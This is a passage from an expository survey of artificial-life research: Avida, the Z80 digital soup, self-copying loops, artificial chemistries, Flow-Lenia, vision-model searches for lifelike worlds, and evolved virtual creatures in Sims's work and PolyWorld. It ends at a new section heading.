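The physicist Christoph Adami's work on Tierra suggests one reason for the stall. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, Adami (1995) treats a population of programs as a learner that adapts to its environment in sudden jumps, which he compares to phase transitions such as the freezing of water. How fast it adapts depends on the mutation rate and population size. If Adami is right, evolution should stop when a population has learned what its environment contains. Tierra's environment contained little except memory, processor time and other programs.

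Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, had already placed the programs on a grid, where each interacted only with its neighbours. They found that this encouraged diversity and helped the population adapt. They also bred programs that performed simple computations, so there was something to learn besides copying.

### How Avida rewards logic

In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution can produce features that need many parts to work together. Darwin worried about this problem in organs such as the eye. Chance alone would almost never assemble such features, so they must have evolved through intermediate forms that were useful in some other way. Fossils preserve few of those forms, but researchers can record every ancestor of a program that evolves in a computer.

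Each Avida program receives processor time in proportion to its length, and gets more if it performs certain logic functions on 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. The only logic instruction is `nand`, which compares two strings and returns a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. For example, `nand` turns 1100 and 1010 into 0111.

The hardest function in the experiment was EQU ("equals"), which returns a 1 wherever the two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program needs at least five `nand` operations to perform EQU, plus instructions to read the strings, move them around and output the result. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it couldn't reproduce.

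| Function | Fewest `nand` operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, but each function is rewarded only once in a program's life. A program that performs all nine functions runs 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. These rewards are a fitness function, even though the programs copy themselves.

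### Stepping stones to EQU

Lenski and colleagues started every population with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, which could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for efficient copying and 35 did nothing. A copy contained 0.225 mutations on average. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations of the ancestor. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions.

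The experimenters varied which functions earned a reward.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it. These populations tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward, because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. But selection did not preserve any of the simpler functions from which EQU could have been built.

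No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The 360 populations in the middle row lived in 36 different environments, one for each way of removing the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment. The difference between 34% and 46% could be due to chance. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU with all rewards in place, the parent of the first program to perform EQU performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each of the eight was missing from at least one parent.

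In one population, for example, the first program to perform EQU reused older parts. It had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program could perform. A single mutation produced EQU, but nearly all the other necessary instructions were already in place.

### Harmful mutations that helped

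That program's lineage took 111 steps, each involving one or more mutations, to get from the original ancestor to EQU. Of these steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% from the parent's level. They may have survived because helpful mutations soon followed in the same line.

Two harmful mutations each reduced fitness by more than half relative to the parent. One disrupted copying, and the next step repaired the damage. The other destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had this damaged code, and a descendant of one of them acquired EQU in the next step. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, it lost EQU, so the mutation had been necessary.

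They repeated the test for all 23 populations. In five, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. Evolution can therefore sometimes cross a dip in fitness, at least if the dip is short and the next mutation comes quickly. The intermediate steps were also unpredictable. In principle, 16 mutations could have produced a program that performs EQU, but the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps.

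EQU never evolved unless the experimenters also rewarded simpler functions that it can build on. Critics could say that these rewards biased the experiment toward EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediates, and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a good answer for a biologist asking whether evolution can produce complex features. The result is less encouraging for someone who wants to evolve intelligence, because the experimenters knew what they wanted and which simpler functions were related to it, and set the rewards accordingly. They set no reward for a tenth function, so a program that performs all nine gains nothing by learning another.

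### Random programs with problems to solve

Avida starts with a handwritten replicator. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Francesco Cicala and colleagues, most of them at Google, started from random bytes and also rewarded computation. Their soup used the Z80 processor, like the earlier soups without tasks, but had 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each.

They divided the programs among 32 niches, each a 128 by 128 grid, and gave each niche a different polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2*n*, ten were quadratic, such as *n*² + *n*, and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program that computes *n*² has to add *n* repeatedly in a loop.

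In each epoch, every program has a one in 64 chance that one of its bytes will change at random. The computer then draws pairs of programs and does the following for each pair:

1. It tests the first program on three different numbers between 0 and 15, one at a time. The number goes into one of the processor's registers, called D, and the answer must appear in another, called E. Arithmetic wraps around at 256.
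2. If any answer is wrong, the pair interacts with a probability of 0.3. If all three are right, the probability is close to 1.
3. If the pair interacts, the computer joins the two programs, with the tested one in front, runs the result and splits it again.

The reward is much smaller than in Avida, since a correct program interacts at most about three times as often as an incorrect one. A program that solves its polynomial but can't copy itself gains only more opportunities to run. To spread, it has to fit the code for both solving and copying into 32 bytes.

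Programs that could do both evolved. As in the earlier soups, replicators that used the stack took over first, and replicators that copied whole blocks of memory later displaced them. The stack method, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, needs a chain of instruction pairs that fills all 32 bytes. That leaves no space for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push spread. Block copying needs only about four bytes because a single instruction, LDIR, copies the whole block. That leaves about 28 bytes free, and the number of solved tasks then rose.

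When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, LDIR still took over, but more slowly, even though every selected pair interacted in those runs and the programs therefore had more opportunities to copy themselves in each epoch. LDIR has an advantage even without tasks, because most mutations in an LDIR program fall outside the few bytes that do the copying.

Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. A third type of replicator evolved, which copied one byte at a time with the instruction LDD and needed its own loop to repeat it. When programs had arithmetic tasks, this replicator consistently but slowly replaced Load–Push, whereas without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The tasks changed how programs reproduced because compact copying code left room for arithmetic.

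### A price on running time

Correct programs paid a small price for slowness. If a program took an average of *k* steps over its three tests, the probability of interaction was:

probability = 1 − 0.3 × *k*/512

The computer stopped any test that reached 512 steps. A program that took 100 steps would therefore have about a 0.94 probability of interacting, and one that never stopped by itself would have a 0.7 probability. In a separate set of 800 runs, Cicala and colleagues replaced the 0.3 with values from 0 to 0.7. Higher values did not affect how often solutions evolved, but programs ran for fewer steps because more of them included an instruction to halt once the answer was ready.

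A few programs used register D to distinguish tests from interactions with other programs. During a test, D contains the input, which is nonzero in 15 cases out of 16, whereas D always starts at zero when two programs interact. Some of these programs halted only when D was not zero, so they stopped early during a test and kept running when there was a neighbour to overwrite. Others skipped the copying routine during tests. These programs remained a minority but became more common as the penalty rose.

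Nobody had intended D as a signal, so this is a small but real example of an organism acquiring a sense. It is not yet the fourth stage, because nothing that happened to the program earlier affects how it reacts to what is in the register now.

### Mixing between niches

Programs usually interacted with immediate neighbours in their own niche, but in 5% of pairings the partner came from anywhere in the population, so a solution to one polynomial could reach niches with other polynomials. Without this mixing, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Solutions to harder polynomials also became less common when half of all pairings were random.

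To test whether each niche was too small to work alone, Cicala and colleagues gave each polynomial a separate population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. That is understandable, because a program whose answers are nearly right may still be many mutations away from a loop that multiplies.

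Solutions to easier polynomials were better stepping stones. By recording which solved niche each program had last received material from, Cicala and colleagues found a route that many populations had followed. They then trained new populations on one polynomial at a time, using two different sequences:

- The obvious sequence began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³.
- The sequence taken from the records began with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*.

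The second sequence worked much better for quadratic and cubic polynomials. Computing *n*² isn't necessarily simpler on a Z80 than computing *n*² + *n*, even though it looks simpler to a person. One evolved program computed *n*² + *n* by adding *n* to a total *n* + 1 times, while another computed *n*² by doing the same and then subtracting *n*. An experimenter who orders tasks by how hard they look to people may therefore choose poor intermediate tasks.

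In a larger experiment with 64 niches, a 32-byte program evolved that computes *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n*. It keeps one running total, which it repeatedly multiplies by *n*, adding 1 twice along the way. For *n* = 2, the total goes from 2 to 4 and 8, then to 17 (twice 8, plus 1), 35 (twice 17, plus 1) and finally 70, which is 64 + 4 + 2. This technique, called Horner's method, avoids storing each power of *n* separately, which the program has no room to do.

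### The same soup with copying built in

Cicala and colleagues tested whether it is an advantage that copying has to evolve by running a control in which copying was built in. Whenever two programs interacted, the computer replaced the second with an exact copy of the first. The niches, tasks, mixing and tests stayed the same. The researchers ran each version 2,000 times.

| Polynomials | Solved when copying had to evolve | Solved when copying was built in |
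|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | in most runs | in most runs |
| 10 quadratic | in about 50 to 60% of runs | in over 96% of runs, on average |
| 4 cubic | in 4 to 7% of runs | in 21 to 31% of runs |

Programs in the control, which had built-in copying, solved more of the hard problems. They could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and could not lose a good solution through faulty copying. An evolved copying routine also takes time to run. A control program computed *n* + 1 in three steps, while one that carried its own copying routine needed 15.

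Cicala and colleagues found, however, that when copying had to evolve, populations reached the same solution by a greater variety of routes, as measured by which niches their ancestors had come from. Raising the mutation rate in the control did not produce the same variety. They do not claim that this variety helped solve the tasks.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether to begin with a chemistry or a ready-made replicator, and it favours the replicator. Part of the disadvantage of starting with a chemistry comes from the 32-byte limit, because a copying routine takes up a smaller share of a longer program. Heredity that can itself evolve might still help over much longer periods, or on problems much harder than cubic polynomials, but the experiment gives no sign of this.

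### Where the direction comes from

Even without a fitness function, selection in these worlds favours compact and reliable copying and, in Tierra, exploiting other programs. It favours logic or arithmetic only if they help a program copy itself.

In Avida and the Z80 soup, computing helped programs replicate because the experimenters rewarded it. The rewards determined both what evolved and what could evolve, since EQU needed rewards for simpler functions and cubic polynomials needed niches with easier polynomials. To reach general AI this way, an experimenter would need a long series of rewarded tasks, from simple arithmetic to human thought, with each step small enough for a few mutations to cross, and nobody knows what those tasks are.

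The soup offers a partial way around this. The experimenters chose its 32 polynomials but not the order in which populations solved them, and the order that emerged was better than the obvious one. Perhaps an experimenter only has to provide a large variety of problems and let the order emerge. But polynomials are closely related, and code that adds in a loop is useful for nearly all the harder ones. Cicala and colleagues list the narrow range of tasks as a limitation of their work. It isn't clear that solutions to some problems would help as much with others if the problems had less in common.

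Ray's alternative was to let organisms create problems for one another, which seems to have directed much of evolution on Earth. Tierra's parasites and cheaters show that this can start in a computer without anyone rewarding it. But a Tierran program can do very little to another except run its code, capture its processor, and compete with it for memory and time. Programs in a world with richer physics would have more ways to help and harm one another, but each encounter would take more computation.

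## Cellular, particle and molecule-like worlds

A program in Tierra runs on an intact processor, and its neighbours cannot write to its memory. A pattern in a simulated space lacks this protection because it is made of the same material as its surroundings, so a neighbour can block it, damage it or take its material. Such worlds come closest to the literal proposal of simple parts that react when they meet.

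### Loops that copy themselves

In 1984 Christopher Langton, who later gave artificial life its name, published a pattern that copies itself in a cellular automaton. Each cell of the grid has one of eight states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. The pattern is a loop of 86 cells, compared with about 200,000 for von Neumann's machine, according to *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009). The loop is so much smaller because Langton left out von Neumann's universal constructor, so it can build only copies of itself.

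The loop is a square ring with a short arm. Instructions travel around its core, inside a protective sheath, and copying takes four steps:

1. Where the ring meets the arm, the stream of instructions splits. One copy continues around the ring and the other goes down the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, each instruction either lengthens the arm or turns it left.
3. After three left turns, the arm runs into itself and closes a second ring.
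4. The connection between the rings breaks, and the new ring keeps its own set of instructions.

The loop both copies its instructions and carries them out, as in von Neumann's design. But the copies are always identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Loops that run out of room leave remains that clog the grid.

*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) describes how Sayama solved both problems. He first added a ninth state that spreads through a broken loop and erases it, freeing the space for others. He then rewrote the rules to handle collisions. A five-cell neighbourhood with nine possible states per cell has 59,049 configurations. An undisturbed loop produces only a small fraction of these, and collisions produce many of the rest. Under Sayama's rules, a loop often survives a collision with altered instructions, which it then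 passes on. He published this version, the evoloop, in 1999.

The evoloop's world has no random mutation. All variation comes from loops colliding, and the same starting pattern always leads to the same history. There is no fitness function either, because loops compete only for space.

Selection made the loops smaller until they reached the minimum size. Sayama and Nehaniv say little about why, but geometry may explain it. Halving the side of a loop cuts the area it encloses to a quarter and roughly halves the number of instructions needed to draw it. A small loop therefore finishes sooner and fits into gaps where a large one would collide with something. A large loop has no compensating advantage, because its extra cells only make it larger.

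When Salzberg and Sayama recorded the instructions of every loop in their simulations, they found much more genetic variety than expected, and it kept changing long after the loops had shrunk to their minimum size. Later versions let loops defend themselves or exchange instructions (a kind of sex) when they collided, and both changes affected the diversity of species. Under slightly different rules, loops also arose in simulations that started with none. But Sayama and Nehaniv report that in nearly all evolving systems of this kind, one or a few species eventually dominate. Changing environments may delay this, though perhaps not indefinitely.

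Evoloops thus reach the second stage, and one version also reaches the first. Nobody has yet evolved a population of von Neumann's much more capable machines. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv edited the tape of one and showed that some changes kill its offspring, some make no difference, and some produce a more complex descendant that can still reproduce. This confirms von Neumann's argument that complexity can grow, but because they made the changes by hand, it does not show that selection would make complexity grow.

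### Atoms that form chains

Tim Hutton's artificial chemistry, first published in 2002, resembles real chemistry more closely because its parts move and form bonds. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* describes how a run starts with one seed chain in a soup of loose parts. A second chain forms alongside the first and separates from it when complete.

Simple rules can produce this behaviour. Suppose each atom has a fixed type, such as a or b, and a state, written as a number, that reactions can change. Loose atoms are in state 0. One rule might be:

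x5 + x0 → x7–x6

Here x stands for any type. An atom in state 5 bonds with a loose atom of its own type, and their states become 7 and 6, which distinguishes the old atom from the new one. Further rules pass state 5 along the chain from one atom to the next. The table shows how a chain e–a–b–f would copy itself, where e marks the start and f marks the end.

| Step | What happens | New chain |
|---|---|---|
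| 1 | e picks up a loose e | e |
| 2 | a picks up a loose a, which bonds to the new e | e–a |
| 3 | b picks up a loose b, which bonds to the new a | e–a–b |
| 4 | f picks up a loose f, which bonds to the new b | e–a–b–f |
| 5 | the two fs let go of each other, and the chains unzip back to e | e–a–b–f, now free |

These rules copy every sequence equally well, so the order of a chain's letters doesn't affect its success, but its length does. If errors occasionally drop an atom, short chains will take over, as short strings would in the hat. Longer chains can spread only if their sequence does something that makes up for needing extra atoms.

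Hutton's second model replaced the grid, which had restricted how molecules could move, with a continuous plane where they travel in straight lines and bounce like billiard balls. Each new chain also builds a circular wall around itself. Anything useful that a chain makes would otherwise drift away and help its rivals too, so the wall lets the chain keep most of the benefit. Kruszewski and Mikolov mention a 2007 version by Hutton as an example of a chemistry whose self-reproducing structures can also evolve. That takes his work to the second stage, from a seeded start. To reach the third stage, chains would have to keep acquiring new functions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and fixed rules for copying and building walls don't provide any.

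Others have taken chain-copying in different directions. Kruszewski and Mikolov also cite a 2013 chemistry by Young and Neshatian that produced self-reproducing structures and stayed much closer to the chemistry of early Earth. JohnnyVon uses small machines instead of atoms. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* notes that Hutton's parts are simpler than JohnnyVon's and so take less computation to simulate. In a later JohnnyVon project, strands copied themselves and then assembled into a mesh the user had chosen. Mutations are defects in manufacturing, so researchers pursuing that goal have little reason to encourage evolution.

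### The EvoGrid

Bruce Damer wanted to start earlier, with simulated molecules and no replicator. *'Toy Universe' Could Solve Life's Origins* reports that he planned a "toy universe" with roughly the properties of Earth's early oceans. Volunteers would run it on their home computers, as they did for SETI@home's search for signals from other civilisations. Damer, Newman and colleagues (2012) hoped in *Cyberbiogenesis and the EvoGrid* that chemists could eventually reproduce the results in a laboratory.

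An ocean is far too large to simulate atom by atom, so the EvoGrid simulates many tiny volumes for short periods. It scores the result of each simulation and uses promising results as starting points for further simulations. This is hill climbing, a search method that keeps changes that improve a score. A random element helps the search continue when no small change improves the score.

The prototype simulated about 1,000 atoms at a time for 1,000 time steps. In one experiment, the search processed 966 simulations, abandoned 61,415 others and found 141 molecules. A control experiment that could not build on good results found 26 molecules, with no sustained growth. The search therefore worked, but only in the sense that it accumulated more bonded atoms than chance did. Damer and his colleagues deliberately used a crude bonding rule because they were testing the search rather than the chemistry.

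In liquid water, 1,000 atoms fill a cube about two nanometres across, roughly a hundred-millionth of the volume of a bacterium. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) per step, so 1,000 steps would cover about a trillionth of a second.

The EvoGrid did not reach the first stage. A larger computer would help, but hill climbing would still work only if the score rose as the simulation got closer to its goal. The size and number of molecules are easy to score, but nobody knows whether increasing them brings the simulation closer to a replicator. A soup full of large, inert molecules could score well and never produce one.

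### Lenia

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2018, gives up atoms altogether. It generalises the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is on or off and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In Lenia a cell can have any value from 0 to 1, and its neighbourhood can be much larger. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, give the rule, which for a world with one kind of material is:

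new *A*(*x*) = clip[*A*(*x*) + *dt* × *U*(*x*)]

*U*(*x*) = sum over *i* of *h<sub>i</sub>* × *G<sub>i</sub>*(*K<sub>i</sub>* ∗ *A* at *x*)

*G<sub>i</sub>*(*u*) = 2e<sup>−(*u* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*)²/(2*σ<sub>i</sub>*²)</sup> − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- *A*(*x*) is the value of the cell at position *x*.
- *K<sub>i</sub>* is a kernel, a set of ring-shaped weights that determines how much neighbours at each distance count. *K<sub>i</sub>* ∗ *A* at *x* is the weighted average of the cells around *x*.
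- *G<sub>i</sub>* is a growth function, which turns that average, *u*, into a number between −1 and 1.
- *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average at which growth is fastest, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is how far the average can stray from it before growth falls off.
- *h<sub>i</sub>* is the weight given to kernel *i*, and *U*(*x*) is the total growth at *x*.
- *dt* is the length of a time step. "Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

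Take a single kernel with *h* = 1, *μ* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.1 and *dt* = 0.1, and a cell whose value is 0.6. If the average around it is 0.3, growth is 1 and the cell rises to 0.7. An average of 0.4 gives growth of 0.21, so the cell rises only to 0.62. At 0.5, growth is −0.73 and the cell falls to 0.53. Cells therefore grow fastest at one particular density and shrink when their surroundings are much denser or sparser.

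Some settings produce compact patterns that glide, spin or divide and look much like microbes. Most don't, and patterns usually vanish or spread over the whole grid because nothing limits how much material can appear or disappear. Each creature also depends on its own settings, which apply to the entire world, so creatures with different settings can't meet.

### How Flow-Lenia lets creatures compete

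Flow-Lenia changes what *U* does. Instead of creating material where *U* is high, the rule moves existing material towards such places. The velocity of the material at each point is:

*F* = (1 − *α*)∇*U* − *α*∇*A*

*α* = clip[(*A*/*β*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

∇*U* points in the direction in which *U* rises fastest, and ∇*A* points towards denser material. The first term pulls material towards high *U*, and the second pushes it away from crowded areas. Their relative weight is set by *α*, which depends on how close the local density is to a critical value *β*. Plantec and colleagues set *n* to 2, so at half the critical density *α* is 0.25 and attraction has three quarters of the weight.

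In each step, Flow-Lenia moves the contents of every cell by *dt* × *F*, spreads them over a small square and divides them among the cells that the square covers. The total never changes, because the shares add up to what the cell contained. This keeps patterns compact. Plantec and colleagues tried the same 105 random settings in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Most produced empty or exploding patterns in Lenia but compact ones in Flow-Lenia.

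Plantec and colleagues attached the weights *h<sub>i</sub>* to the material, so each creature carries part of its own physics as it moves. When material with different weights arrives in the same cell, everything in the cell takes on one set of weights, usually the set that arrived with more material. Because material is conserved, a creature can grow only by converting another creature's material. The weights act as genes, and a creature has to defend its material to preserve them.

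The 2025 experiments lasted 500,000 steps and started with 64 random creatures. Occasionally the computer changed the weights in a random patch of 10 by 10 cells, because a mutation in a single cell would soon lose to its neighbours. There was no fitness function. Plantec and colleagues compared this basic world with two others. In the "food" world, creatures constantly lost mass and had to eat or convert others to survive. In the "dissipative" world, the computer regularly removed material and added new random creatures.

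In all three worlds, some sets of weights displaced others, went extinct or formed stable structures with different sets. The surviving sets formed branching trees when plotted over time. Their number rose more slowly than the mutation rate, which suggests that they were competing. The creatures had in effect reached the second stage, but in an unusual way, because a successful set of weights spreads by converting material and need not belong to an entity that builds a copy of itself.

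The evidence for anything further is weak. Plantec and colleagues measured evolutionary activity with two statistics, which rise when sets of weights persist or spread. Food and turnover seemed to increase activity, as theories of the origin of life predict. But the worlds contained different amounts of material, and when they corrected for this, the basic world had the most activity on average. Diversity also grew steadily in the basic world, but this may mean little, because mutations add random numbers to the weights and nothing stops the weights from drifting further apart. The analysis also counted any difference in weights as a new species, even if it had no visible effect.

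When Plantec and colleagues used a fitness function, they evolved creatures that moved quickly, found their way around obstacles or followed a chemical trail to its source. They reported no such abilities from the runs without one.

The outcome also depends on the rule for resolving conflicts between weights. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) introduced a rule that lets weights persist in places that suit them, even when more material arrives with other weights. This rule produced more evolutionary activity than any other they tried. Such details are hard to choose by intuition, which is a reason to automate the choice.

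### Searching for worlds with a vision model

Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL) looks for promising worlds without needing a person to inspect each one. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) vary the rules or starting state of a simulation, turn each run into pictures and score them with a vision-language model. They mainly use CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text from the internet. CLIP converts each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and those with similar content get similar lists.

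ASAL has three objectives:

| Objective | Score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | similarity between the picture at a chosen time and a written description, averaged over the chosen times | highest |
| Continuing novelty | similarity between each picture and the most similar earlier picture from the same run, averaged over time | lowest |
| Diversity | similarity between each simulation and the most similar other one in a set, averaged over the set | lowest |

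For example, a pattern that alternates between two shapes does badly on novelty because every picture from the third onwards repeats an earlier one.

Using the first objective, Kumar and colleagues found simulations that resembled written prompts. In Particle Life, where coloured particles attract or repel one another, "a caterpillar" appeared only with at least 1,000 particles. They also searched for a neural cellular automaton, whose update rule is a small neural network, that would produce "one cell" and then "two cells". They concluded that the resulting rule makes self-replication possible. That conclusion is generous, because the score measures only whether the pictures match the prompts at the right times, not whether the second cell could divide again.

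They searched for novelty by testing all 262,144 rules in a family that includes the Game of Life, which ranked in the top 5%. They did not run this search in Lenia or in Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain there. They searched Lenia and Boids for diversity, and found many new Lenia creatures that look like cells under a microscope.

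### Does the search find life or pictures of life?

One criticism is that a search guided by a model trained on human data will find whatever looks lifelike to people. Kumar and colleagues would partly agree, since they chose CLIP to stand in for a human observer. When they replaced it with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, the results looked almost as diverse, whereas comparing raw pixels worked much worse, so text isn't essential. But both models learned from large collections of images, and the experimenters judged the results by eye, so the test doesn't rule out this bias. The Game of Life's high rank doesn't rule it out either, because the Game of Life became famous because people found it interesting to watch.

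The more serious problem is that a vision model can miss evolution. Whether it would detect the parasites in Tierra, for example, depends entirely on how the programs are drawn. It could also mistake other changes for evolution, because a world can keep changing its appearance without anything being inherited. ASAL's Lenia runs lasted only 256 steps, compared with 500,000 in the Flow-Lenia experiments, so they show which patterns form but leave almost no time for those patterns to evolve.

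A successor, ASAL++, shows the influence of human concepts more directly. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) used a second model, Gemma-3, to generate the next target from each Lenia simulation. The targets leaned heavily towards biology. For example, "a pepperoni pizza" was followed by "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that Gemma-3's training data caused this, but they also asked for "lifelike behaviour" in at least one version of their instructions, which probably contributed.

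The gain in novelty was small. On a scale where 0 means every picture repeats an earlier one, the average score rose by 0.009 between the first and last of eight rounds, to an overall average of 0.052. When each simulation also had to match all the earlier targets, the rise was only 0.002, within the margin of error. Later rounds started from the best settings of earlier ones, so some of the gain may come from more searching. Early trials in Flow-Lenia showed no interesting behaviour.

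Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested whether models can replace human taste. They recreated Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing favourites among mutated offspring and building on one another's work. In their version, vision-language models made the choices. The table gives two measures of how varied the resulting pictures were, one based on appearance and the other on written descriptions.

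| Who chose | Variety of appearance | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings the model did barely better than chance on these measures, largely because it kept repeating the same choices. Giving it 1,000 personalities seemed to close most of the gap. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in runs with many personalities were noisy, uninterpretable patterns that were almost absent under other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that these act like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there. If so, a search for novelty can fail by finding either familiar things that people would recognise or meaningless things that only a model would rate as new. ASAL's novelty score could have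 the same weakness, though this evidence is indirect because Picbreeder is not a simulation of life and ASAL uses its model differently.

*TerraLingua* (2026) objects more generally that prompting a model to explore builds in an agenda instead of letting novelty arise on its own. This is plainly true of the target objective. It matters to an engineer only if the agenda excludes the worlds that would evolve furthest, and nobody can currently tell whether it does.

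Michel and colleagues searched Flow-Lenia worlds without a vision model, scoring them on evolutionary activity, how far the data could be compressed, and how matter was distributed at different scales. Their program picked a target combination of scores, altered the settings of the earlier run that came closest, and tried again. It covered far more of the possible combinations than random search did. These measures also reflect what the experimenters consider important, but a world doesn't need to look familiar to score well, and the evolutionary activity measure responds to the spread of inherited variants.

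They then reran some of the worlds on larger grids and for longer, and found structures bigger than the original grid. Small, short runs are the only practical way to test thousands of worlds, but testing this way may rule out some that become interesting only with more space or time.

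## Worlds in which bodies, senses and brains evolve

None of the programs, loops or Lenia creatures described so far learned anything during its lifetime. Researchers who want to study behaviour usually skip the chemistry and supply a body, some senses or a neural network. These experiments can reach the fourth stage, behaviour guided by memory and learning, but the more an experimenter supplies, the less of the result is due to evolution.

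### Creatures made of blocks

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, evolved bodies and brains together. His creatures are made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and they move in a simulated three-dimensional world, either on a floor with gravity or in water. Each creature grows from a genome that is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node describes a block, and each arrow attaches one block to another. Two arrows leading to the same "leg" node give the body two legs, and an arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of similar segments. Every node also contains a small neural circuit, so each copy of a leg has its own controller.

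Sims supplied the physics, the genetic language, sensors for joint angles, contact and light, and 23 kinds of "neuron". Some do arithmetic, while others store a value or produce a steady rhythm. He also chose a fitness function for each run, such as speed in water or on land, jump height, or speed towards a light. A typical population had 300 creatures, and each had a trial of perhaps ten simulated seconds. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. A run of 100 generations involved at most 30,000 trials and took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

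Sims designed none of the movements that evolved. Some creatures swam with flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some hopped, some crawled like inchworms, and some rocked themselves forward by waving an appendage in the air. Among the creatures selected for following a light, a few evolved fins that steered them towards it, while others failed to turn when the light was in certain positions. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Sims also made creatures compete with one another, and his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows contests for control of a green cube.

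The video includes outtakes of creatures that evolved unexpected ways to cheat. A tall creature can reach a high speed just by falling over, so Sims let each land creature collapse before its trial began. He also warned that evolution would inevitably exploit any error in the physics that gave creatures free energy. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how other researchers later replicated his results on ordinary PCs and in some cases extended them.

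Sims's creatures show that evolution can quickly find working bodies and reflexes if someone supplies suitable parts. They do not reach the fourth stage. A creature can follow a light by reacting to the light's current position, and although some neurons could store values, Sims did not select for learning.

### PolyWorld and neural complexity

PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in the same year, selects agents implicitly, without scoring their behaviour. Its agents share a flat world, and each has simple vision and a neural network that controls a few actions, including moving, eating, fighting and mating. All activity uses energy, and eating restores it. When two agents meet and both try to mate, they have a child with a mixture of their genes. An agent that loses a fight may die and become food for others. Yaeger supplied the bodies, senses and actions, as well as a rule by which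 connections between neurons change with experience. Evolution determined how the network was wired.

Yaeger and his colleagues tracked the neural complexity of these networks. This measure is high when different parts of a network do different things but still influence one another. It is low if the neurons all act independently or all do the same thing. Neural complexity rose over many generations, but that doesn't prove that selection favoured it. A population that starts out simple has little room to become simpler, so random changes alone tend to raise the average. This is called a passive trend, as opposed to one driven by selection. Miconi (2008) argued in *Evolution and Complexity* that the growth of complexity in evolution is most reasonably seen as passive.

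To separate the two explanations, *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) compared runs with and without natural selection. In the runs without it, the population statistics were kept the same, but agents reproduced and died at random, so their networks could only drift. The comparison showed that selection can drive complexity upwards in some circumstances and hold it steady in others.

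*Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues, 2010) reports that the complexity of the agents' networks grew during periods when their behaviour was still adapting to their world. This suggests that the growth stops once behaviour is good enough, because a more complex network then gives no advantage. Adami's work on Tierra pointed to a similar limit, since a population can learn only what its environment contains. Network size may also have limited complexity. *Energy costs and neural complexity evolution in changing environments* (2025) lists Yaeger and Sporns's first study among those that restricted network size.

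### Learning from a trail of numbers

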